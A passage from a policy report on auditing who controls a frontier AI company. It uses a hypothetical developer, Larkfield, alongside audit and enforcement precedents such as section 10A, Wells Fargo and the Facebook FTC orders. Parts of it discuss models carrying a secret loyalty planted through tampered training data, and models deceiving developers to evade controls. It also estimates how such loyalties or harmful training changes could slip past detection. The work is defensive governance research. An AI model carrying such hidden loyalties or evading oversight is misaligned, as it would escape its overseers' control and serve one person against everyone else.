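| Trigger | A likely illegal act, material to the accounts, that the company has not remedied | A possible material breach of the laws governing the company's business, a threat to its survival, or anything short of a clean opinion | A possible breach or licensing problem that could matter to the regulator, doubts about survival, or anything short of a clean opinion |
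| Recipient | The board, then the SEC | The company's supervisor or the audit regulator, as each country decides | The Financial Conduct Authority, and the Prudential Regulation Authority for banks and insurers |
| Deadline | One business day for the company, then one more for the auditor | "Promptly" | Without undue delay |
| Legal protection | No private lawsuit over what the report contains | A report in good faith breaches no contract or secrecy law | The same, if the auditor reasonably believes that the information is relevant |

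Only section 10A applies to the large American developers. The European rule covers listed companies formed under the law of an EU member state, and the British one covers financial firms.

### The section 10A clock at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield is listed, and its accountants discover that the founder has privately let another company, which the founder owns, use $400 million of Larkfield's computing power without paying. Larkfield's accounts record the cost as research.

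| Date in 2027 | What happens | Deadline in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The accountants find the arrangement and start checking whether it was illegal | None |
| Wednesday 10 March | They inform management and the audit committee | "As soon as practicable" |
| Wednesday 7 April | Nobody has corrected the accounts, and the accountants decide that they cannot give a standard opinion | None; they judge whether the company has had enough time |
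| Thursday 8 April | They deliver their report to the full board | "As soon as practicable" |
| Friday 9 April | Larkfield must notify the SEC and give the accountants a copy of the notice | One business day |
| Monday 12 April | If no copy arrived on Friday, the accountants must send the SEC their own report | One more business day |

An accounting firm that resigns over the missing notice must still give the SEC its report by Monday.

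The fixed deadlines cover only the last two steps. The accountants spent more than five weeks on the earlier steps, whose timing was largely up to them, and the founder had known about the problem since 10 March. That delay may be tolerable when suppliers and banks hold copies of the evidence, but it would be dangerous if the auditor suspected a secret loyalty, because the founder could use those weeks to have staff delete the training records.

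### Why auditors rarely report

GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress, counted 29 section 10A reports between 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year. Enron and WorldCom collapsed during that period. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a statement on the website of the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The numbers have stayed low, at fewer than ten a year according to the SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025).

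The accounting profession's explanation is that companies usually correct the problem once an auditor raises it, so the duty to report never arises. SEC officials agreed this was one reason but suggested that auditors also sometimes decided no report was necessary, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000). By then the SEC had identified seven other cases in which an auditor might have been required to report to it. Three had led to active enforcement cases, and in the other four the SEC found no sign of an illegal act that the auditor had to report.

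Both explanations predict few reports, so the number of reports alone cannot show which is correct. The SEC has argued that section 10A gives auditors leverage to make management correct illegal acts, even though the reports are confidential. If that leverage works, auditors will seldom have to report anything.

Fraud research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales suggests another reason for the small number of reports, which is that auditors seldom find fraud. If their rates for large companies held for 4,000 listed companies, about 10%, or 400, would be committing securities fraud in any year. A third of those frauds, about 133, would come to light, and auditors would be the first to expose a tenth of these, or about 13, before subtracting the companies that corrected themselves. Fewer than ten reports a year is therefore roughly what one would expect even if auditors report what they find.

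A duty to report control problems would have the same weakness unless the auditor also had a duty to look for them. American accountants have resisted a stronger duty to look. In 2023 their regulator, the PCAOB, proposed that they search more actively for clients' lawbreaking. It set this "controversial" project aside in November 2024 (Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*).

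The few reports that auditors made were useful. By May 2003 the SEC had taken action against 8 of the 29 companies and was investigating 10 more. It had closed the remaining 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem. It had also brought seven cases against auditors who allegedly failed to report.

### Which findings the auditor should report

Section 10A would not cover most of what an auditor of control might find at Larkfield. A founder who runs a model without guardrails after the safety committee has refused permission breaks a company rule but probably not the law. A duty to report concentrated control would need its own triggers, which are proposed below.

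| Finding | Evidence the auditor needs | Working days to report |
|---|---|---|
| An executive carried out something the board or a committee had refused, and hid it from the directors | A record of the refusal, plus a log or bill showing that the act went ahead | 5 |
| One person kept directing the strongest models alone after the auditor had warned the directors | Usage logs from before and after the warning | 5 |
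| A senior executive had the usage logs altered or switched off, without a legitimate reason | System records, or two witnesses | 1 |
| A model may have a secret loyalty | Two independent kinds of evidence, such as tampered training data and a bias towards one person | 1, without warning the suspects |
| The company punished a director, employee or auditor for helping the audit | A document or witness connecting the punishment to the audit | 5 |
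| The company withheld records needed to check any of the above | The written request, and the refusal or missed deadline | 5 |

The founder's 63.8% of the votes is not on the list because, although serious, it is public and lawful, and a regulator would learn nothing from a yearly reminder. Late approvals are also left off unless they hide one of the listed acts. Under the second row, the company gets a chance to correct itself, an idea taken from section 10A. It gets no such chance under the first row, because an executive who has already deceived the directors could use the time to deceive them again.

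The standard of proof is hardest to set for secret loyalties. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models have one, and that a behavioural test flags 60% of those models and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 30 disloyal models and 95 honest ones, so only 24% of the flagged models would be disloyal. Now suppose that the auditor also searches the training data, and finds apparent tampering in the data for half of the disloyal models and 2% of the honest ones. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and the auditor reports only models with both, it would report 15 disloyal models and about two honest ones, and nearly 90% of its reports would be correct.

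Under that standard, however, the auditor would report only 15 of the 50 disloyal models. As a compromise, the auditor could send the regulator a preliminary notice after the first warning sign, asking it only to make sure the company keeps its old models and training records.

A British case shows why the law should state when an auditor's suspicion is enough to require a report. In August 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined PwC, the first time it had fined an audit firm. PwC had come to suspect fraud while auditing London Capital & Finance, an investment company that later collapsed. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate and approved them, but the regulator held that it should have reported its suspicion anyway.

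Larkfield might dispute a finding, and might be right. The auditor should still report on time and attach a reply from company directors who are not under suspicion. If the dispute is technical, a second audit team could repeat the test within, say, 20 working days and send its result to the same recipients. An auditor who turns out to be wrong should correct the record, but should be liable in court only for a deliberate falsehood. Reports should stay confidential while the regulator investigates, since an accusation could ruin an innocent person or move the share price. Each regulator could publish a yearly count of the reports it received and closed, so the public can see whether it ignores them.

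Writing such a list of triggers into law now could create pointless requirements and miss the most important risks, because no AI company is known to have commissioned this kind of audit. Amodei has argued that safety legislation written before the dangers of AI were clear might have had the same problems. A company could first try the list in a contract that authorises its auditor to report to a named authority. The authority would have no duty to respond, but the trial would show which triggers produce false alarms.

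### What the AI laws cover

The laws and agreements now in place mostly require developers, rather than auditors, to report, and they mostly concern accidents.

| Instrument | Main audit or reporting duty | From when | Is control of the company covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly summarise risks from internal use of models | January 2026 | No, although a developer's safety framework must describe its internal governance |
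| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | Law: January 2027; audits: 2028 | Only as far as those rules reach it |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | No |
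| EU Code of Practice | Have qualified outsiders evaluate models, and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, for companies that sign | Possibly |
| White House Accord | Have an outsider assess whether the company's controls on its models work | Signed September 2026; voluntary | No |

**California.** One of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A secret loyalty might qualify, but if the chief executive ordered it, the company could argue that the model was obeying its developer and deceived only the other directors and staff. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could mention exclusive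 access, but the law does not require a list of who can use the models.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Registration may help officials find out who owns a company. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, but this duty would not cover a founder overruling the board unless that caused a safety incident.

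The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These developers must have a third party audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock et al.). This duty is the best basis in American AI law for an audit of control. If Larkfield's framework stated that two managers must approve any use of a dangerous model, an auditor could reasonably ask to see the approvals. Larkfield could avoid that request by leaving the rule out of its framework.

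*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Act's duty to report incidents depends on how one reads its definition of a serious incident. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the next month. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Companies that are unsure whether an AI agent's break-in counts as a serious incident are unlikely to report that the chief executive has sidelined a committee.

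The Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An appendix gives concentration of power as an example of other risks to consider, but does not specify whether this includes power inside the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and Meta has refused.

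**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it morally binding. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

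1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, for misalignment and for hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The reports therefore go no further than the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The fourth layer is sensible if the committee can resist the chief executive, but none of the four layers would stop Larkfield's founder from replacing the committee.

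The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law, and proposals already exist. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic had published a more detailed plan in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the plan would give developers 15 days to report serious security incidents to a federal agency, and that evaluators would be rated and assigned to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the rules to four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. An evaluator checking only for these risks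 would have no reason to report that a founder had bypassed the board.

A federal law that overrode state laws could reduce what auditors examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules described this override in far more detail than it described the institutions that would assess companies. Anthropic wants Congress to override state safety laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own plan. If Congress overrode them with a weaker law, Illinois's audits could be canceled before the first takes place.

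### Securities regulators and attorneys general

Anthropic is now a listed company, so its accountants already have the section 10A duty, as do those of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI's accountants would take on the duty when the company filed a registration statement for a share sale, even before its shares traded.

The SEC protects investors, so it is mostly concerned with whether a company truthfully describes how it is controlled. If Larkfield's prospectus said that two people approve every unguarded use of a model, but the founder regularly used one alone, the SEC could investigate whether the company had misled investors. It would have much less to investigate if the prospectus said plainly that the founder can do anything. Listed companies must also disclose within four business days any exemption they give a senior executive from certain parts of their ethics code.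 That rule, which followed the Enron scandal, could expose a formal waiver for Larkfield's founder, but not an unrecorded favour from an administrator.

State attorneys general have a broader reason to care about control when a charity is involved. Delaware's attorney general, whose office reviewed OpenAI's restructuring with California's, announced in October 2025 that the terms included advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. This is perhaps the closest existing duty to the one proposed here. It would cover a change to the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors, but probably not a gradual decline in directors' willingness to contradict the chief executive, since that changes no document. Larkfield has no charity in its structure, so an attorney general would have a comparable role in its auditor's reporting only if a new law or a contract created one.

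### When the state wants control for itself

An auditor's report on control names the people who can direct a company's strongest models and describes the safeguards that do not work. A government that wanted to use those models for its own ends would learn from it whom to threaten and what to demand. It might also offer to overlook the findings in return for access to the models. The chief executive would then remain powerful and also owe the president a favour.

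Governments have already put pressure on AI companies without using audits. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official in such a dispute would find a confidential audit file on the company's internal weaknesses very useful. *Dario's Treebeard Problem* (Ojha) describes Amodei's related fear that AI might work very efficiently for institutions that already have coercive power.

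An administration can also be too friendly to the companies being audited. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nobody has shown that the donation led to any favors, but an auditor with a finding about a major donor would have reason to wonder whether officials would read it fairly. Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. If he alone could appoint and dismiss its members, auditors could not rely on it to be impartial about his allies or opponents.

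An auditor can send each report to several recipients so that no single recipient can bury it or secretly exploit it. Suppose Larkfield's auditor reports to a federal agency, a state attorney general and a committee of Congress, and each has a 50% chance of ignoring the report. If they decide independently, the chance that all three ignore it is 12.5%. But more recipients also make a leak more likely. If each has a 10% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 27%. The benefit also shrinks if one political party controls all three offices, because they will tend to ignore the same reports.

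Courts could limit what officials do with a report. The auditor could give the authorities a short summary and keep the evidence under seal, so an official would have to persuade a judge to see more. Judges are harder to remove from office than regulators, but they act slowly and decide only the disputes that someone brings to them. When Anthropic challenged the government's measures against it, a federal judge in California suspended them about a month after they began, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one. A company with less money might have given in before the first ruling.

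One advantage of reporting to a legislature is that its members come from rival parties. American law already requires the president to tell congressional leaders of both parties about secret intelligence operations, even when only eight members of Congress may know. A similar group could receive reports on control, so that neither party could use a report without the other knowing. Congress will be in a good position to check the president from January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But that may change at the next election, and politicians have stronger reasons than most officials to leak a damaging report about a famous company.

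The auditors could instead report only to the private oversight board that accredits them. Such a board could not seize a model or jail a founder, so trusting it with the reports would be less dangerous, but it could do less in an emergency. Being private would not necessarily protect it from politics. The PCAOB is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and can remove them. Its chair was forced out in July 2025, and the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors that year, down from 51 the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

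Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body when other forms of oversight have failed to deal with them. Trying other oversight first limits how much the state learns, and it works at a company whose directors can act. At Larkfield, the founder can remove the directors, so waiting for them to fail would mainly give the founder more time. Larkfield's auditor should report the most serious findings to outsiders at once and leave the rest with the board.

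Tax law offers a model for restricting what officials may do with such reports. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters locked it in a safe. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, White House staff and most cabinet members to ask for a tax audit of a particular person, and a tax official who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. A law on AI audits could similarly forbid officials to use a report to obtain access to a model, a contract or a political favour. It could also require each authority to log everyone who opens a report and let the company's auditor see the log.

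## Making the company change its governance

A regulator could agree with every finding about Larkfield's founder and still be unable to change anything at the company, because no American agency has general authority to decide who must approve the use of a developer's strongest model. Larkfield's critics could press it to change in three ways, which differ in strength.

| Power | What the company must do | What happens if it refuses |
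|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Answer in public by a deadline, with reasons for anything it rejects | Bad publicity |
| Contractual duty | Make the changes it agreed to in advance | The other party can go to an arbitrator or a court |
| Corrective order | Make the change that a regulator or court demands | Penalties, contempt of court or limits on its business |

Recommendations work best on leaders who care about their reputation. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report regularly on their progress with the recommendations they accept. But Larkfield's founder could reject every recommendation, explain why publicly, and still hold 63.8% of the votes.

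A contract can commit a company to a response before anyone knows whom the audit will embarrass. Stein and colleagues advise AI developers to commit in advance to particular actions for particular audit results. Larkfield might promise that if an audit finds that someone ran its strongest model without a second approval, it will change its system to block such runs within ten working days. That promise could be difficult to enforce, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the auditor would have to sue its own client. Delaware law also gives a company's board the authority to manage it, so a court might not enforce a contract that hands the board's main decisions to an outsider. The duty would be safer in Larkfield's charter, which shareholders can enforce, with a two-thirds vote required to change it. The founder has slightly less than two-thirds of the votes and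 so could not remove the duty alone.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is part contract and part order. The company negotiated the terms, including its safety committee's power to halt a release, but a public official can enforce them.

### Why auditors do not give the orders

Accounting separates finding a fault from ordering its repair. The SEC's independence rules forbid auditors from acting as a client's management or auditing their own work.

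Suppose Larkfield's auditor orders the company to make the finance chief the second approver for unguarded use of the strongest model. A year later, the finance chief has approved all 60 of the founder's requests, most of them within a minute. The auditor would have to report that its own remedy had failed, so it would be tempted to conclude that the remedy was working well enough. The founder could also tell the directors that the auditor designed the system and should answer for it.

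An auditor who only makes recommendations runs the same risk to a lesser degree. Specifying the result and leaving the design to the company helps. For example, if the auditor recommends that nobody be able to start an unguarded run alone, the auditor can later test whether this holds without defending anyone's choice of approver.

An auditor that cannot give orders needs someone else who can. In most of the precedents that follow, a public authority or a court gave the order, the company worked out how to comply, and an outsider checked its work.

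### The cap on Wells Fargo

In 2016, regulators revealed that employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened accounts without customers' permission in order to earn sales bonuses. Banking Dive puts the number of these accounts at roughly 3.5 million. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without managing the risks, and its weak controls had kept serious problems from reaching the board.

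The Fed had known about some of Wells Fargo's problems for years. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that the Fed sent the bank private letters about its risk management from 2013 to 2017, without success.

In February 2018 the Fed issued a public order barring Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. Every director had to sign the order. The Fed also announced that the bank would replace four directors that year, although the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the order itself did not require this.

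Wells Fargo (2018) gave the board 60 days to submit a plan for improving its oversight, and the company 60 days to submit one for managing risk. Once the Fed approved the plans, independent reviewers would confirm by 30 September 2018 that the company had carried them out. The cap would stay until the Fed was satisfied with the reviews. After the cap ended, a second review would test whether the improvements worked and would last.

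The bank missed that deadline by more than six years. The House Financial Services Committee staff found that the board repeatedly let management submit incomplete plans, even after detailed feedback, and that some leaders cared more about lifting the cap than about fixing the weaknesses that led to it. In March 2019 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, told Congress that the bank had already made the improvements to board governance that the Fed wanted. He announced his departure about two weeks later. The committee's Republican staff concluded in a separate report that the bank was no closer to complying with its regulators' orders than when Sloan's team took over in 2016.

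The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment of the bank's governance (Federal Reserve (2025)). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, once the bank had completed the second outside review (Federal Reserve (2026)).

The cap succeeded where the private letters had failed, probably because delay cost the bank money. Wells Fargo estimated that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, and the cap would stay in place until the bank proved that it had improved. A similar order for an AI company could limit the computing power available to its strongest unreleased models until an outsider confirmed that no one person could direct them. But Wells Fargo took seven years, which would be far too long for a company whose models change every few months.

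According to the House Democratic staff, Wells Fargo had a policy until 2017 that allowed it to misuse legal privilege to hide documents from its regulators and its own board. It also withheld documents from the independent consultant who was evaluating its sales practices. An order to reform should therefore give the outside reviewer its own right to the company's records.

### Facebook's two privacy orders

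In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. Facebook settled, and the order became final in 2012. It required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years. Facebook used PwC for these assessments.

PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls operated "with sufficient effectiveness" from February 2015 to February 2017 (Black America Web, *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*, 2018). By then, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already harvested the data of 87 million users, as the privacy group EPIC (2018) pointed out. Facebook had known about the misuse since 2015. It is unclear whether the company told PwC.

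The method made such a failure likely. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that Facebook and Google had chosen a kind of assessment that relies on management's own assertion that it has a reasonable programme. The assessor then looks for evidence that the programme exists. A security expert quoted by Gray compared a similar scheme to a high jump in which the athletes design their own bar. Another expert contrasted checking that a company has a password policy with trying to set up an account with a weak password. Larkfield's auditor would be making the second kind of check when it asks an administrator to grant access without approval.

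After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. The new settlement, which it announced in July 2019, included a $5 billion penalty and, more unusually, limits on the chief executive. The FTC (2019) and its commissioners described these changes:

- A new board committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and an independent nominating committee chooses its members.
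- Only this committee can remove the company's privacy compliance officers.
- Mark Zuckerberg and those officers must separately certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and a false certificate can bring personal penalties.
- The assessor must gather and test its own evidence, and meets the committee every quarter without management present.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

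The company also had to change its charter to protect the committee. Removing members for their good-faith actions on the committee now takes two-thirds of the votes. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) pointed out in *In re Facebook, Inc* that this is more than Zuckerberg controls. The same threshold would give little protection at Larkfield, where the founder is only 6.7 million votes short of two-thirds and one friendly fund could supply them. With a three-quarters threshold, the founder would need about 26 million more. The strongest protection would require a majority of the votes that the founder does not hold.

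The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Chopra objected that the settlement did not meaningfully change Facebook's structure or financial incentives, and that the company could still decide for itself how much data to collect as long as it documented its decisions. He also noted that Facebook had broken the earlier order while PwC was assessing the company, and that paid overseers may have the wrong incentives.

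Simons and colleagues replied that the FTC could not have won more in court. It could not prove that Facebook's board structure was illegal, so a judge was unlikely to order any change to it without the company's consent. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a court to reform control of an AI company, because a founder's voting majority is usually lawful too.

The order took some privacy decisions out of Zuckerberg's sole control but left his power over everything else unchanged. It also left Facebook's business model alone, as Chopra said, but for an audit of control, who can make decisions matters more than how the company earns money.

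Later assessments were harsher. A new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, did not rely on management's assertions and found that Facebook had laid the foundations but moved too slowly in several areas, according to MLex. The new rules may not be the only reason, since PwC had already found Facebook's controls inadequate in 2019, while still working under the old order (The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*). The scandal alone may have made assessors more careful.

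In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had broken the second order too. Most of the conduct it described took place before the order took effect in 2020, so the allegations are weak evidence about whether the new committee works. The gaps the assessor found in the privacy programme are better evidence, and the FTC said they posed substantial risks. It proposed barring Meta from launching new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied.

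That proposal would bring the assessor close to running the company. The assessor would judge only compliance, but every launch would depend on its signature, and a refusal could cost Meta billions. The assessor would therefore be under great pressure to sign.

Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement, and an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025)). The government argued in April 2026 that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). Meta's lawyer has told a federal judge in Washington that only the court has authority over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). A corrective order for an AI company should state from the start who can tighten it and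 on what evidence.

### The monitor at Apple

In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Apple had conspired with five large publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered Apple to reform its antitrust training and compliance, and in October appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor the reforms for two years.

Apple and Bromwich were in dispute within weeks. Bromwich asked to interview Apple's directors and most senior executives. Apple replied that the order required him to assess its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and that some of the people on his list had nothing to do with e-books. It also objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee. His first bill, for about two weeks, was $138,432.

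Apple asked the courts to suspend the monitorship. Cote refused in January 2014. An appeals court also refused in February, but it interpreted Bromwich's mandate as allowing him to examine only whether Apple had suitable compliance policies and explained them to its staff, not whether the staff were obeying the law. In 2015 the same court declined to remove him, though it criticised him for giving a statement that the government used against Apple.

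The monitorship ended on schedule in October 2015. The Justice Department said Apple now had meaningful antitrust policies and training but had never really cooperated with the monitor.

An outsider with Bromwich's final mandate could have confirmed that Larkfield had a two-person rule and taught it to everyone, but would have had no right to check whether the founder followed it. An order on control therefore has to cover conduct too. It should also fix the fees, the timetable and the people available for interview before the monitor arrives, because a company can contest each of these in court.

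### Britain's skilled persons

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets British financial regulators have an outsider investigate a company and write a report, without first going to court. The outsider, called a "skilled person", is usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator can approve the company's choice or make the appointment itself. The company pays either way, and its staff and contractors have to help.

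One of the best-known reviews concerned the Royal Bank of Scotland. In November 2013, Lawrence Tomlinson, a government adviser, accused the bank's Global Restructuring Group of profiting from struggling small businesses it was supposed to rescue. The Financial Conduct Authority required a skilled person's review and in early 2014 appointed the consulting firm Promontory, which worked with the accountants Mazars. They studied 207 businesses and reported in September 2016 that inappropriate treatment was widespread, although they did not find that the bank had set out to ruin healthy companies.

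RBS apologised, set aside £400 million for refunds and compensation, and created a complaints process. The regulator at first published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018. That July the regulator said it could not discipline the bank or its managers over the group's conduct, because most commercial lending was outside its powers.

The skilled person had good access and reached a clear conclusion, but this did not give the regulator powers it lacked. A legislature that created similar reviews for AI companies would also have to decide which changes the regulator could order afterwards. Otherwise, a review of Larkfield could take two and a half years, as this one did, and result in nothing more than a letter to the founder.

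### American monitors since 2025

The United States has become less willing to use corporate monitors. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, May 2025) sets out how the Justice Department's Criminal Division decides whether to impose a monitor and how it chooses and supervises one. According to Mondaq, a companion memo limits monitors to cases where a company cannot be expected to build an effective compliance programme or prevent further misconduct without outside help. Monitors' mandates must be narrow. The department also began reviewing all existing monitorships.

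The most notable changes in the US Department of Justice's new policy on corporate monitors include limits on costs and regular meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors (Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025)). Both would have helped in the Apple dispute. But the policy also makes prosecutors less likely to impose a monitor on a company that can show them an impressive compliance programme, even if the chief executive can ignore that programme.

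The department had already ended the monitorships of the commodities trader Glencore more than a year early, in March 2025. Boeing, facing prosecution over two fatal crashes, agreed in 2024 to a plea deal that included an independent monitor, but a judge rejected the deal. Under the agreement it reached in May 2025, Boeing hires a compliance consultant instead.

Researchers know little about whether monitors work, partly because monitors' reports usually stay secret. In 2009 the GAO found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its settlements with companies, many of which involved monitors, were reducing corporate crime. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, by Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy, provides the best statistical evidence. It found that companies with a monitor in place committed roughly a fifth fewer violations than similar companies without one, but the improvement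 faded after the monitor left. Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. If the monitors did cause the improvement, they restrained the companies without changing them much, so an AI company might need a permanent auditor after a temporary monitor leaves.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also create a body that has power over the company. Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on individual posts and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is the board's own tally, and it counts a small concession the same as a complete reform.

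The Oversight Board's most famous case shows how the two powers work together. In January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension in May but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It gave the company six months to impose a penalty that the rules did allow, and left the choice of penalty to Facebook. Facebook set the suspension at two years.

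Meta's Oversight Board has much less control over the company's rules than over individual moderation decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but it could not reverse them.

Yoshino and Lemos urge AI companies to set up comparable bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and members whom the company can remove only for good cause. They find that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of this standard because its trustees serve one-year terms and shareholders can override it in ways that outsiders do not understand well. However, the trust can elect directors, which the Oversight Board cannot do. A body at Larkfield that could rule only on single cases could still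 be useful if those cases included whether the founder may run a particular model alone.

### Changes that someone could order at an AI company

The table below is a proposal, based on the precedents above.

| Change | Who could order it | How to verify it | How the company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a bypassed approval | Outside directors, or an arbitrator under the audit contract | Attempt a run without approval, then compare approvals with the usage log | Appoint a compliant approver, or reclassify the run as something that needs no approval |
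| Require two people for changes to training | An arbitrator, or a regulator under a new law | Submit a harmless change under one name and see whether the system refuses it | Choose a second person who obeys the first, or declare constant emergencies |
| Widen access to a model | Outside directors, or a regulator under a new law | Compare the model's fingerprint, guardrails and computing limits across accounts | Give everyone else an older version or very little computing power |
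| Add independent directors | Shareholders, or an agency through a settlement | Check the directors' ties to the founder and the rules for removing them | Pick loyal outsiders, or take decisions outside the board |
| Freeze a disputed decision | A court, or an arbitrator for a short period | Record the model's fingerprint, permissions and running jobs, then check them again | Act before the freeze begins, or through another company |

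At Larkfield today, only the founder could be sure of getting any of these changes made, unless the charter or a contract gave someone else that power. An agency could negotiate some of them if it caught the company breaking another law, as the FTC did with Facebook. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk from a model, but it cannot choose the developer's directors.

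**Restoring an approval.** The auditor must not declare success too early. Larkfield's founder ran the strongest model without guardrails 14 times in six months and never had approval in time. Suppose that after the order, the founder still bypasses the approval one time in five. At the same rate of use, there would be about seven runs in the next three months, and the chance that all seven had approval would be 0.8^7, or about 21%. Over six months and 14 runs, that chance falls to about 4%. This is one reason to copy the Wells Fargo order, which had one review to check whether the bank had made the changes and a later one to check whether they worked.

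Requiring a second person to approve each training change protects little if the person making the change can choose the reviewer. Suppose Larkfield has 20 qualified reviewers, two of whom would approve anything for the founder. If the system assigns reviewers at random, a harmful change reaches one of those two 10% of the time. A secret loyalty that needed three separate changes would get past all three reviews only once in a thousand attempts. The founder's helpers could improve those odds by withdrawing a change whenever they drew an honest reviewer and submitting it again, so the log has to keep withdrawn changes too. In an emergency, one person could be allowed to return the model to an earlier approved version, but not to install a new one.

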